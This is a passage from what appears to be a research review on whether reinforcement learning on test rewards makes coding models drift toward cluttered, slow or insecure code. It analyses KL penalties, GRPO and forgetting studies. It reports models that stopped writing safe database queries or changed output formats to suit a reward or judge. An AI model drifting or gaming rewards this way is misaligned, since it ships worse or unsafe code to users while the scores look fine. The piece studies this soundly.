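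Reweighting describes the 7B model's result well. The clean share of its passing programs was 36.7% both before training (18 of 49) and after (47 of 128), even though the pass rate more than doubled. In the smaller models that share fell, from 29% to 12% at 0.5B and from 39% to 27% at 3B. But the 7B model was no safer on SafeSQL, and with one reported result per size, it's hard to tell whether the differences come from model size or from chance in a particular run. The results are therefore weak evidence that larger models are safer because they can pick out individual correct programs instead of relying on a general style.

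### A control group without a quality reward

The APPS+ solutions average 152 tokens, which leaves little room for good or bad structure. When Robeyns and Aitchison planned their own experiment, they also found the original APPS problems, and those of two other common benchmarks, too simple for quality metrics to distinguish between solutions. They instead had Gemini 2.5 Pro generate 200 tasks, each with a poorly written program for the model to improve.

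Their control group was rewarded for passing tests and for putting the answer in a single well-formed block of code, but not for quality. They scored quality as 1/(1 + W), where W is the sum of the checker's findings, weighted from 0.5 for the mildest to 10 for critical ones. A program with no findings scores 1, and one with a single finding of the mildest kind scores 0.67. Unlike the MyPy check, this score falls with every additional finding.

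After training, the control versions of Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and OLMo 2 1B scored 0.766, 0.859 and 0.791 for quality, while the versions with a quality reward scored 0.878, 0.894 and 0.864. We can't tell from this comparison whether quality declined in the control models. But because no program can score above 1, their average quality can't have fallen by more than about 0.23, 0.14 and 0.21.

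The human judges preferred the quality-trained version of Qwen 78.6% of the time (95% confidence interval: 71.6% to 84.3%). They may have preferred it partly because more of its code worked, since it also scored higher on the tests (0.690 against 0.567).

Clutter in this experiment's sample programs is hard to attribute to training, because the starting programs in the tasks contain the same kind of clutter. One control program sets a variable to record whether it found an item and then never uses that variable. Others import modules they don't need. One of the starting programs computes a cryptographic hash of every category name for no reason. The control models may have learned to write such things, or they may have failed to remove what they were given.

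Training with the quality reward didn't eliminate unnecessary code either. One program produced after this training computes a hash and never uses it. Another checks whether its input is a list and silently skips any element that isn't an integer, much as the defensive search function drops invalid starting points. The control version of this second program is shorter.

### When the tests check more

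Unlike maintainability, security and speed show in how a program behaves, so a test can check them by attacking a database query or setting a time limit. Experiments that change what the tests check therefore show how closely a model's habits follow the reward.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) studied code speed in *Correctness vs Efficiency*. They trained models on competitive programming problems with a reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise, and varied which tests counted. The loosest reward used only inputs shorter than 100 characters, on which even a slow brute-force program finishes in time. Stricter rewards included longer inputs, and the strictest used every test. Within each setting, all runs started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same problems, so the tests were the only planned difference.

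They then evaluated every model on the full set of tests for recent contest problems. On hard problems, models trained with looser rewards ran out of time or memory more often, while those trained with stricter rewards gave wrong answers or crashed more often. These differences nearly canceled out, so all the models solved about the same number of problems. The pattern held for 32B models in three settings (writing a solution after reasoning, using a Python tool, and working in a terminal) and across random seeds.

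A program that runs out of time may also have a bug that would have appeared if it had kept running. To check this, Zheng and colleagues reran those programs with 100 times the time limit. Between 16% and 40% then passed every test, so they were correct but slow. Further checks on the rest showed that 5% to 32% of the original time and memory failures were incorrect programs, but the pattern remained.

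The trade-off appeared only near the limit of a model's ability. The 32B model showed it on hard problems but not on medium ones, while a 7B model already showed it on medium problems. A simple explanation is that brute force is easier to get right, so a slow solution gives a model the best chance of a correct answer when it can barely solve the problem. Loose tests therefore favor slow code on such problems. On problems well within its ability, the model can write a program that is both fast and correct. If messy code has a pass-rate advantage for similar reasons, the pressure on maintainability would also move to harder problems as models improve.

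Zheng and colleagues also found evidence that a model's tendency to write fast programs extends across problems. When they averaged the weights of a loosely trained and a strictly trained model, the resulting model's programs timed out at a rate between those of the two originals. When they extrapolated the weights along the same line past the strict model, the new model's programs ran faster than the strict model's by an average factor of 1.14 on the 141 problems that both solved. A language model compared the faster and slower programs and attributed 47.9% of the improvements to better algorithms or data structures. Moving the weights in a single direction thus changed the approach to many unrelated problems, as one would expect if training had selected a style.

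This is the largest of the experiments described here. Its training runs lasted 4,000 to 8,000 steps and used no KL penalty. But it compares models trained under different tests, so it doesn't show whether loose tests made programs slower than they were before training. *RLPF* (2026) has the same limitation. In that study, 36.6% of the correct programs from a model trained only for correctness failed to run faster than a baseline, compared with 15.0% for a model also rewarded for speed. That comparison used one random seed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), standard training on tests also did worse than training with speed-aware rewards, and gains in correctness carried over less as the speed requirement tightened.

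Adding more tests does not necessarily push a model to write more efficient code. Zheng and colleagues trained one model on a dataset with many tests but mostly small inputs, and another on a dataset with fewer tests but a much wider range of input sizes. The first model's code ran out of time or memory on 28.9% of hard problems, and the second's on 15.8%.

Yao and colleagues have comparable results for security. In one variant of their method, they replaced the checker with unit tests written to expose security flaws. Models trained this way wrote clean SafeSQL queries on 82% to 89% of tasks, compared with 5% to 8% under ordinary tests. The smallest model became less accurate, with a correctness pass rate of 46% instead of 78%, while the 3B model lost only about 3.5 points and the 7B model about 2.4. The smallest model lost much less when its reward came from the checker, so the tests themselves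 caused part of the drop.

Better tests can't protect maintainability in the same way. A badly named variable, a duplicated block of logic or a branch that never runs doesn't change the program's output on any input. Such flaws can affect a test-only reward only by making the model more or less likely to write a correct program.

### The measurements that are missing

A strong test of the drift thesis would start from a model that writes maintainable code, train it for a long time on tests alone, and track several graded measures of maintainability throughout. None of the experiments above does all of this, and studies of code quality are usually too narrow to fill the gap. Kadam found that only 70 of 628 studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one their technique was meant to improve.

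In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four code models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five different rewards, for up to 719 steps. One reward depended only on running the tests and another only on static checks. They evaluated the results by pass rate and the resources used in training, but not by code quality. They could have measured drift in quality directly, with almost no extra work, by running their static checker on code from the test-only models before and after training. Any drift might have been small, though, because the test reward changed some pass rates very little. It raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score from 88.4% to 91.5% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and left its score on the harder LiveCodeBench almost unchanged, at 29.1% compared with 29.7%.

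*Orchard* (2026) tracked a measure of quality during reinforcement learning on real software tasks. A language model judged, among other things, whether each fix was small and addressed the root cause, and the scores it gave rose as training continued. But those judgments were part of a reward, so the rise shows that a model can learn to write fixes the judge prefers. It doesn't show how quality would have changed if the model had been trained on tests alone.

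Companies that sell coding models have mostly reported on code quality when describing efforts to improve it. Cognition trained its SWE-1.5 model to write less verbose code with fewer unnecessary error handlers. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes penalties for needless branching, duplicated logic and dead code. It reports that the trained model scored 5.6 percentage points higher on the Slop-Bench benchmark than Kimi K2.6, the model Cosine started from. Cosine reports no comparison with a version of Kimi trained only to pass tests, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the penalties or whether quality would have fallen without them.

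## Does a penalty for leaving the starting model protect its coding style?

Yao and colleagues trained their models with a KL penalty, and the models still stopped writing safe database queries. The coefficient β was 0.001, which is too small to do much to discourage a change of style. A penalty a hundred times stronger would discourage a model from changing its style for a small gain in pass rate, but it would also hold back learning, and none of the recent coding runs described below used one.

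### The objective and its optimum

For a single problem, a trainer using the penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(y) is the reward of program y, the average is over programs drawn from π, and π_ref is the reference model. A short derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the best policy by differentiating with respect to each program's probability while requiring the probabilities to sum to one. At the optimum, every program satisfies

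r(y) − β × (ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + c = 0,

with the same constant c throughout. Solving for π(y) gives the reweighting formula used earlier, with 1/β as the weight on reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A small β makes the exponent large. At β = 0.001, passing the tests multiplies a program's weight by e^1000, so the ideal policy almost never fails.

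Dividing the formula for one program by the formula for another gives

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

If both programs pass, the exponent is zero and the ratio is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

The test reward alone does not guarantee this. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that a policy that always writes one particular passing program earns the same reward as one that keeps the whole original mix of passing programs. With any positive penalty weight β, the original mix scores higher. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the filtered distribution described earlier.

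But the model has to be able to represent that distribution. Dymetman gives a toy example in which it can't. The model writes strings of three symbols, and a string is valid if its first and last symbols match. It chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it cannot simply copy the first. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three strings that repeat one symbol throughout, whereas the filtered distribution would have given about half its probability to the other six valid strings. At β = 0.1, training put 97% on just one of the three repeating strings.

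A less restricted model could represent the right mix, but it also collapsed when β was small, because the early push toward valid strings led training away from that mix. Dymetman offers this as a qualitative prediction for large models and has not proved it for them. For code, the equivalent of the repeated symbol would be a template that works on many problems, whether or not it is pleasant to read.

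### The price of a new style

Suppose the reference model writes messy code 40% of the time. A policy that always writes messy code, but keeps the relative probabilities of the messy programs, has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92 nats, from the reference model. *Rate or Fate?* splits the divergence exactly into one part for the shares of two classes of answer and another for changes within each class. Its classes are correct and incorrect answers, but the split also works for clean and messy code. Changes within a class can only add to the total, so any policy that always writes messy code has a divergence of at least ln(1/0.4). *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) gives the same lower bound for any number of classes.

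At β = 0.001, this penalty is 0.00092, compared with a reward of 1 for passing the tests. The complete switch increases the net reward if it raises the model's pass rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

For a model that can choose only its style, and not which individual programs will pass, the reward in the formula becomes the style's pass rate. The odds of messy code are then multiplied by e^(δ/β), where δ is its pass-rate advantage. Starting from 40% messy code, the optimum is:

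| Pass-rate advantage of messy code | Messy share at β = 0.1 | Messy share at β = 0.01 | Messy share at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 40% | 42% | 64% |
| 1 point | 42% | 64% | almost 100% |
| 5 points | 52% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 20 points | 83% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The penalty coefficient β acts roughly as a threshold for the messy style's advantage in pass rate. If the advantage is well below β, the style barely changes, but if it is several times larger than β, the messy style becomes dominant. At β = 0.001, the threshold is a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small for most experiments to detect. If programs pass about half the time, measuring a gap with a standard error that small would take around 500,000 programs in each style.

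Starting from a model that almost always writes clean code doesn't help much either. If the reference model writes clean code 99% of the time and messy code passes the tests one percentage point more often, the optimal policy writes messy code about 3% of the time with a penalty coefficient of β = 0.01, but more than 99% of the time with β = 0.001.

The same calculation applies to Yao and colleagues' 7B model, whose share of flawed database queries rose from 12% to 94%. That shift implies a KL divergence of at least 1.8 nats from the starting model, which at their β reduces reward by at least 0.0018. If only the way the model built its queries could change, an average reward advantage of about 0.005 for pasting in user input would have made 94% the optimum. The penalty was too weak to do much to prevent the shift, though this doesn't explain what started it.

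The table shows where ideal training ends, and the penalty has even less effect along the way. In the simplified model in *Rate or Fate?*, the penalty pulls the log-odds back at a rate of β times the distance they have moved, so there is hardly any pull at first. If messy code has a one-point advantage and β is 0.001, then in the time training without the penalty takes to raise the messy share from 40% to 64%, training with the penalty raises it to 63%.

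### How GRPO changes the price

When trainers use a reward model that predicts human ratings, they often subtract the penalty from the reward one token at a time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the amount as β times the difference between the token's log-probability under the policy and under the reference. These amounts add up to β times the difference for the whole program, so a complete switch of style incurs the full 0.92β penalty on average.

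GRPO instead puts the penalty in the training objective and averages it over the tokens in each response. DeepSeek (2025), in its report on the DeepSeek-V3.2 model, writes GRPO's formula with the reward term inside the same average. For a program of 200 tokens, the update therefore divides both terms by 200. A penalty of 0.92 nats becomes about 0.0046 nats per token, but the balance between penalty and reward stays the same for programs of equal length. The penalty would become 200 times weaker relative to the reward only if a trainer averaged it over tokens and left the reward term undivided.

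The version that Robeyns and Aitchison used divides the reward term, but not the penalty, by the group's standard deviation, which weakens the penalty relative to the reward. If half the programs in a group pass, the standard deviation is 0.5, so β = 0.001 has the effect that 0.0005 would have without the division. If 1 program in 16 passes, the equivalent is about 0.00024. The penalty is therefore weaker on problems that the model rarely solves, where a given gap in pass rates has the largest effect on style. DeepSeek's formula for V3.2 leaves out this division.

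The penalty's effect also depends on how the divergence is estimated. A common estimator is ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is the ratio of a token's probability under the reference to its probability under the policy. Its average is correct, but on fresh samples its average gradient is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which grows without limit as one of the reference model's habits disappears. In the example with a one-point advantage and β = 0.001, this would leave about 6% of the code clean instead of less than 0.01%.

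That remnant is a side effect of the estimator, which some developers have corrected or replaced. DeepSeek corrected it for V3.2 after finding that it gives very large weights to tokens that have become much rarer than in the reference model, which makes training noisy. Cursor chose a different estimator for Composer 2 because the usual one's estimates become extremely variable as the trained model moves away from the reference model, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

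### How strong the penalty is in practice

The coding experiments by Yao and colleagues and by Robeyns and Aitchison both used β = 0.001. *LEGO-RL* (2026) also used this value. It reports three training runs for coding agents (models that work on software tasks over many steps). Its training pool had 2,699 tasks, and each response could be up to 170,000 tokens long.

Other trainers have dropped the penalty altogether. DAPO, an open-source training system from 2025, removed it, and the Dr. GRPO algorithm of Liu and colleagues has none. According to Dymetman, those who remove the penalty believe it is too conservative for models that learn to reason at length. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to alternate between reasoning and using tools, sets the penalty's weight, β, to zero.

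DeepSeek found that the best strength for the penalty on leaving the starting model varies by subject, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. Cursor kept a penalty when training Composer 2.

These reports from late 2025 and 2026 show no single standard. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds little consensus among the developers of leading open models on core choices about the algorithm. But in the calculations above, a coding style with a one-point advantage would take over almost completely whether the penalty weight is 0 or 0.001.

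Minimizing a KL divergence can also teach a model new habits. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics and coding, each by fine-tuning followed by GRPO. It then trained a single model to match the experts by minimizing a KL divergence on that model's own outputs. If a coding expert had learned to write cluttered code, this last stage would teach the final model to do the same.

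### Replacing the reference model

Some trainers periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Huang and colleagues name DeepSeek and ProRL, a method for long reinforcement learning runs, as examples. The penalty then limits how far the model moves between replacements but not how far it moves in total.

If a model can choose only its style, each round multiplies the odds of messy code by e^(δ/β). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that round i has the same optimum as a single round with a penalty of β/i, provided that the earlier rounds reached their optima. With the strongest penalty in the table, β = 0.1, and a one-point advantage, the messy share is 42% after the first round, 64% after the tenth and 99% after the fiftieth. If the model could pick out individual passing programs, replacing the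 reference would do no harm, because each new reference would keep the old ratios between those programs.

Trainers have good reasons to replace the reference model anyway. Huang and colleagues prove that a fixed penalty can fail even to help find the best answers. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives a best answer at least one time in six. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes that answer exponentially rare before recovering it, even though the average reward rises the whole time. A penalty for leaving the starting model doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak for the model to improve much, and a weak penalty pushes back strongly only after the best answer has nearly vanished.

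Their proof covers answers that earn higher rewards, not cleaner code that earns equal rewards, but a weak penalty takes effect just as late when the style changes. If clean code passes one percentage point less often, its odds have to fall by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, before a penalty with β = 0.001 offsets that disadvantage.

Regularly replacing the reference model lets trainers use a stronger penalty in each round, which keeps individual steps small while still allowing large changes overall. In experiments on training from human preferences, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that replacement worked better than gradually lowering β, even when the two had the same optimum in theory. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes departures from the policy that generated the latest samples. Without this penalty,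 GRPO's error rate rose during training in the paper's tests on models trained from scratch and rewarded only at the end of a task. Such penalties make training more stable, but they don't measure how far the model has moved from its original coding style.

### Experiments with and without the penalty

In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) tested how well the penalty preserves what a model can already do. They looked at problems that a model solves during training and later fails, even though the set of training problems never changes. For the coding experiments, they trained three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters on 320 short Python problems.

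Without a penalty, the models became more reliable but solved a narrower range of problems. The Qwen3 model's single-attempt pass rate rose from 32% to 63%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 85% to 70%. For the Llama model, the single-attempt pass rate rose from 24% to 61%, and the share solved in 64 attempts fell from 81% to 70%.

Shen and colleagues then added a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with its strength β set to 0.001 or 0.01. On coding, the stronger penalty preserved most of the 64-attempt figure but sharply limited how much the models learned. On mathematics, where the starting models had more left to learn, both penalties limited learning and neither prevented forgetting very well. In another mathematics experiment, high learning rates made training collapse, and the penalty didn't reliably prevent it.

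The large effect at β = 0.01 is surprising given the formula. By Dymetman's calculation, a β of about 0.45 would limit a model that starts with a 50% pass rate to 90%. At 0.01, the ideal policy would pass virtually every time, so the penalty should hardly limit learning.

The likely explanation is that a real model can't raise its pass rate while diverging from the starting model by only the theoretical minimum. Its responses in these experiments could run to 3,072 tokens, including reasoning, and an update that makes a program more likely to pass also changes the wording of everything around it. If those changes add up to 50 nats, they lower the reward by half a point at β = 0.01. Training may also have been too short for the model to reach the optimum.

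The same could be true of style. The figure of 0.92 nats rests on the assumption that the model changes only its style, so the penalty may protect style better than the table suggests. How much better depends on how small the penalty is for changing one habit. The switch in Yao and colleagues' database queries suggests that the penalty for changing some habits is small at β = 0.001. Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement of style at β = 0.01.

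The number of problems a model can solve is also a poor measure of how it writes the solutions. A model could keep solving every problem while adding a redundant check to each program. Shen and colleagues' results concern existing skills, so they apply to maintainability only if the penalty restrains changes in coding style in a similar way.

Two other studies found that small penalties slow the loss of variety in a model's outputs, which matters because a style that has become rare is hard to recover. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested several models, including a 7B code model, and found that a penalty with β = 0.005 slowed the decline in variety under all four reward methods. Those rewards were based on the model's own confidence, though, so they favored low variety much more directly than tests do. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained models to operate graphical interfaces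 and found that variety fell sharply without a small penalty.

Composer 2 is a rare case where we know something about coding style during commercial training with a KL penalty. Cursor noticed that the model had started leaving long chains of reasoning in its code comments, and it sometimes adds rewards in response to habits like this. The KL penalty did not prevent this visible change in how the model wrote code, but this isn't a clean test of the drift thesis because the reward already covered more than passing tests, including coding style and the length of the work.

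Shen and colleagues had more success with replay, which stores correct answers from earlier in training and keeps raising their probability slightly. For the Qwen3 coding model, replay raised the 64-attempt pass rate from 70% to 84% and the single-attempt pass rate from 63% to 65%. The stored programs keep their original style, so replay might also preserve some of the model's early coding habits while interfering less with learning than a strong penalty would. However, the researchers did not measure style, and replay would preserve messy programs just as much as clean ones.

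### Whose habits the penalty protects

Even a strong penalty only protects the habits of the reference model. When training uses human preferences, the reference model is often the fine-tuned model, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fine-tuning teaches formatting, among other things. If the example answers used for fine-tuning were full of unnecessary checks, the penalty would favor such checks.

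A strong penalty would even limit improvements in style. Suppose the fine-tuned model writes messy code 80% of the time, but clean code passes one percentage point more often. If the model can change only its style, the optimum is still 78% messy at β = 0.1, but almost entirely clean at β = 0.001. A strong penalty is therefore useful only if the starting style is worth keeping or if the tests reward something worse.

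This objection weakens the hope that a penalty would keep code close to what people write. It doesn't show that the penalty fails to prevent drift, because a model whose code was equally cluttered before reinforcement learning hasn't drifted.

The risk that the penalty preserves cluttered code is greater when reinforcement learning happens in several stages. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models with reinforcement learning, trained the final model on their outputs, and then gave that model thousands of further steps of reinforcement learning. If the reference for those last steps was the model trained on the specialists' outputs, it already had any clutter the specialists had picked up, and the penalty would have helped to preserve it.

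## Does reinforcement learning stay close to the starting model without a penalty?

Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning usually keeps a model closer to its starting point than training on answers from another source does. Most of the evidence comes from research on catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning a new task. This research is good evidence that a model keeps its skills on other tasks, but much weaker evidence that it keeps its coding style on the task it is learning.

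### Learning a new task without losing old ones

Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, science questions and tool use. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. The supervised fine-tuning runs used the same prompts, with worked answers from stronger models for the mathematics and science questions.

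A model can seem to forget little only because it has learned little. To avoid this problem, one study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared how much old ability was lost under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning at the same accuracy on the new task. It measured old ability on six unrelated benchmarks, including the short programming problems of HumanEval. With reinforcement learning, the old scores hardly changed as accuracy on the new task improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with a loss of old abilities, and in mathematics even small gains came with substantial losses.

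To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers built a toy task small enough for hundreds of training runs. A small network was given a picture of a handwritten digit and had to output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. Forgetting was the network's loss of accuracy at recognizing pictures of clothing, which it had learned earlier. The KL divergence from the starting network, measured only on the digit task, explained almost all the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The fit was looser in the language models (R² = 0.71). The researchers averaged this divergence over the starting model's outputs, whereas the usual KL penalty averages over the outputs of the model being trained.

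Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting distribution, and fine-tuned on those instead of using reinforcement learning. The resulting networks forgot the least. This suggests that reinforcement learning protects old skills because the network ends up close to where it started, and that any other method that ends up equally close would protect them too.

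GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways: it learns from the model's own current answers, and it makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these on the science questions by testing four methods:

| Source of the answers | Uses correct and wrong answers | Uses only correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | GRPO: little forgetting | 1–0 REINFORCE: little forgetting |
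| A fixed dataset | SimPO: more forgetting | Supervised fine-tuning: more forgetting |

The source of the answers made the difference, and learning from mistakes did not.

### Why a model's own answers help

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned the 8B Llama model on a larger model's answers to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, it gained 25.5 percentage points on Countdown but lost an average of 36.4 on other tasks. With GRPO, it gained 60.4 points and lost nothing on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

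Their explanation starts from the two directions of the KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning penalizes a model for giving low probability to any of the example answers, so the model spreads out to cover them all, which is called mode-covering behavior. Reinforcement learning penalizes a model for giving answers that earn little reward, so the model can settle on some good answers and ignore others, which is called mode-seeking behavior.

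In a simulation, mode-seeking caused more forgetting than mode-covering when a single bell curve stood for the whole model, but less when the model had one curve for old knowledge and another for the new task. The two-curve version is closer to a language model, which has many separate skills. In that version, mode-seeking moved the new-task curve and left the old one largely alone, while mode-covering pulled probability away from the old curve, which lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old knowledge. Mode-seeking also began to cause forgetting when the new task lay farther away.

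This account gives less reason to expect that the model's coding style will survive. Mode-seeking protects performance on old tasks, but on the trained task it can lead the model to keep one kind of good answer and drop another.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained a model that handles images and text on seven tasks, one after another. By the end, scores had fallen from their best on each task by an average of 10.4 points with supervised fine-tuning and 2.3 points with GRPO. They attribute the difference to GRPO's selective updates. GRPO changes nothing when every answer in a group gets the same reward, while supervised fine-tuning keeps pushing the model toward the example answer whether or not the model is ready to learn it.

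Chen, Razin and colleagues were responding to an earlier version of this argument, which credited the way GRPO computes advantages, but their results also count against the newer version. Plain REINFORCE makes no comparison within a group, so it keeps updating even when every answer is correct, yet it still caused little forgetting. After training on instruction following, the 8B Llama model lost 7.7 points on other tasks with REINFORCE, 3.4 with GRPO and 27.8 with supervised fine-tuning. Selective updates may help somewhat, but they don't seem to be the main reason for the low forgetting.

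The learning rate is a more serious complication. Lai and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the learning rate and the source of the answers separately while training models to imitate stronger ones, and found that the learning rate determined how much the models forgot. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) likewise found that supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than earlier work had reported if trainers choose its settings to preserve old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for both methods, so the learning rate is less able to explain their result. Still, the advantage of on-policy training is probably smaller than the most dramatic comparisons suggest.

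The link between distance and forgetting is also weaker than the toy task suggested. Across the experiments in *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation was 0.52, so distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) describes two training runs that moved their models almost exactly the same distance by another measure, but one model kept 83% of its old performance and the other kept 95%.

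One test in *Retaining by Doing* is especially hard for the simple theory to explain. Chen, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers that the starting model had written. These answers follow the filtered distribution, which is the closest always-correct policy to the starting model, yet the fine-tuned models forgot a great deal. The 1B Llama model lost 34.6 points after training on general-knowledge questions this way, more than the 28.9 it lost after training on a larger model's answers. The models may have memorized particular answers instead of learning the distribution, since they trained on at most five answers per question and made two passes over them. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass removed most of the forgetting.

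### Keeping abilities while changing style

All these studies measure forgetting by counting correct answers on other tasks. For code, HumanEval counts solutions that pass tests. These scores, like Shen and colleagues' counts of solved problems, don't show changes in how the code is written.

A model can also change its coding style completely without moving far from the starting model. Switching Yao and colleagues' 7B model to unsafe database queries requires a divergence of only about 2.1 nats by the measure that Shenfeld and colleagues used to predict forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, GRPO moved two small models by an estimated 70.6 and 34.9 on Countdown, even with a KL penalty of β = 0.05, and neither lost a full point on other tasks. A model can evidently move much farther than a change of style requires without losing its other abilities.

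Results for individual tokens are similar. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares the predictions of a 32B model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. After training without a KL penalty, the model's predictions were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions in its answers, while supervised fine-tuning changed many more. But inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens into the starting model's answers recovered the gain in accuracy. A few tokens can also determine coding style. For example, once a model starts to paste a user's input into a database query, the rest of the line follows from that choice.

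On-policy training can even make it easier to change a model's style. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained models to give shorter answers. When the current model kept generating the training data, answers quickly became much shorter and accuracy held. With a fixed dataset, answers became only slightly shorter and accuracy fell substantially.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning should make a model drift more than supervised fine-tuning does, because example answers tie the model to human language, while a reward for the final result puts no pressure on how it writes its reasoning. The paper links this to the odd and sometimes illegible reasoning of recent models. Code has to run, which limits how far it can drift, but its names, comments and unnecessary branches can drift almost as freely as reasoning.

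### Measurements of style

Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the best theoretical case for preservation in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*. They model answers that can be right or wrong and can also take several forms, such as "4" or "four". They prove that reinforcement learning leaves the balance among the forms unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning shifts answers toward the form the teacher uses most, which can introduce mistakes.

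The proof assumes that every form of a correct answer earns the same reward, that the starting model has no preference among them, and that training follows the exact gradient instead of an estimate from samples. All three assumptions usually fail for coding models. The starting preference matters even if the other two hold, because Liang and colleagues' update rule raises a correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability. If "4" starts at 30% and "four" at 20%, the first update raises the score of "4" 1.5 times as much as the score of "four", so "4" widens its lead. Lochab and colleagues predicted the same advantage for common solutions.

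On-policy training can replace one style with another quickly. In *Echo Chamber*, models learning from their own samples switched answer formats within one pass over the data. Removing the small KL penalty gave similar performance. When Zhao and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, β, from 0.001 to 0.01, the model still came to prefer the same format, but it kept writing some answers in prose and ended up about as accurate. At least in mathematics, then, a moderate penalty preserved some variety of style that on-policy sampling alone did not.

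*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) tested a task closer to code. A model built to answer database problems in five styles was trained with GRPO and the usual KL penalty, and most of its answers collapsed into one style. Computing the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which makes the penalty rise steeply when the model stops using one of its original styles, greatly reduced the collapse.

Some of the changes reported in 2026 are improvements. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) reports that some models moved toward more efficient code and made more use of built-in library functions, which their starting versions had rarely done. This finding is based on reading sample solutions, not on a systematic count. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a model that writes its own software tools began dividing them into helper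 functions, which many programmers would call good structure, after such code earned high rewards in steps 3 to 5 of training. By step 6 it was doing so even where the extra functions broke a naming rule and made the tool fail.

*How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) reduced each program to its sequence of control-flow keywords, such as "if" and "for", and counted the distinct sequences among the solutions to each problem. In two models, the share of distinct sequences stayed between about 0.34 and 0.37 throughout GRPO training. This is evidence against a collapse into one template, but the models could have replaced every old structure with a new one and still produced the same share.

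How much style changes also depends on the feedback. SDPO is an on-policy method in which a model learns from its own outputs and acts as its own teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that SDPO limited the loss of other abilities when a model trained on LiveCodeBench. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) measured the variety of words within each program. After 50 steps, the score was 0.027 under SDPO, close to the starting model's 0.025, but 0.052 under another on-policy method that also showed the teacher the model's other attempts at the problem.

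*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes a run in which the model's answer format changed almost completely with no increase in reward. The model wrote database queries, and a language model judged their quality. None of its first 400 answers wrapped the query in explanatory prose, but 391 of its last 400 did. The final evaluation didn't accept that format and gave the model a score of zero. Rewarding only passing tests would have prevented this change if the tests couldn't run the wrapped queries, but it wouldn't prevent a similar change inside a working program. This run was an outlier among many, so it shows only that such drift is possible.

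### Answers from an older version of the model

Large training systems often relax the rule that every answer must come from the current model, so that their hardware stays busy. Some machines keep generating programs while another updates the model, so a program may come from a version several updates old. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that a single batch can mix programs from several versions of the model.

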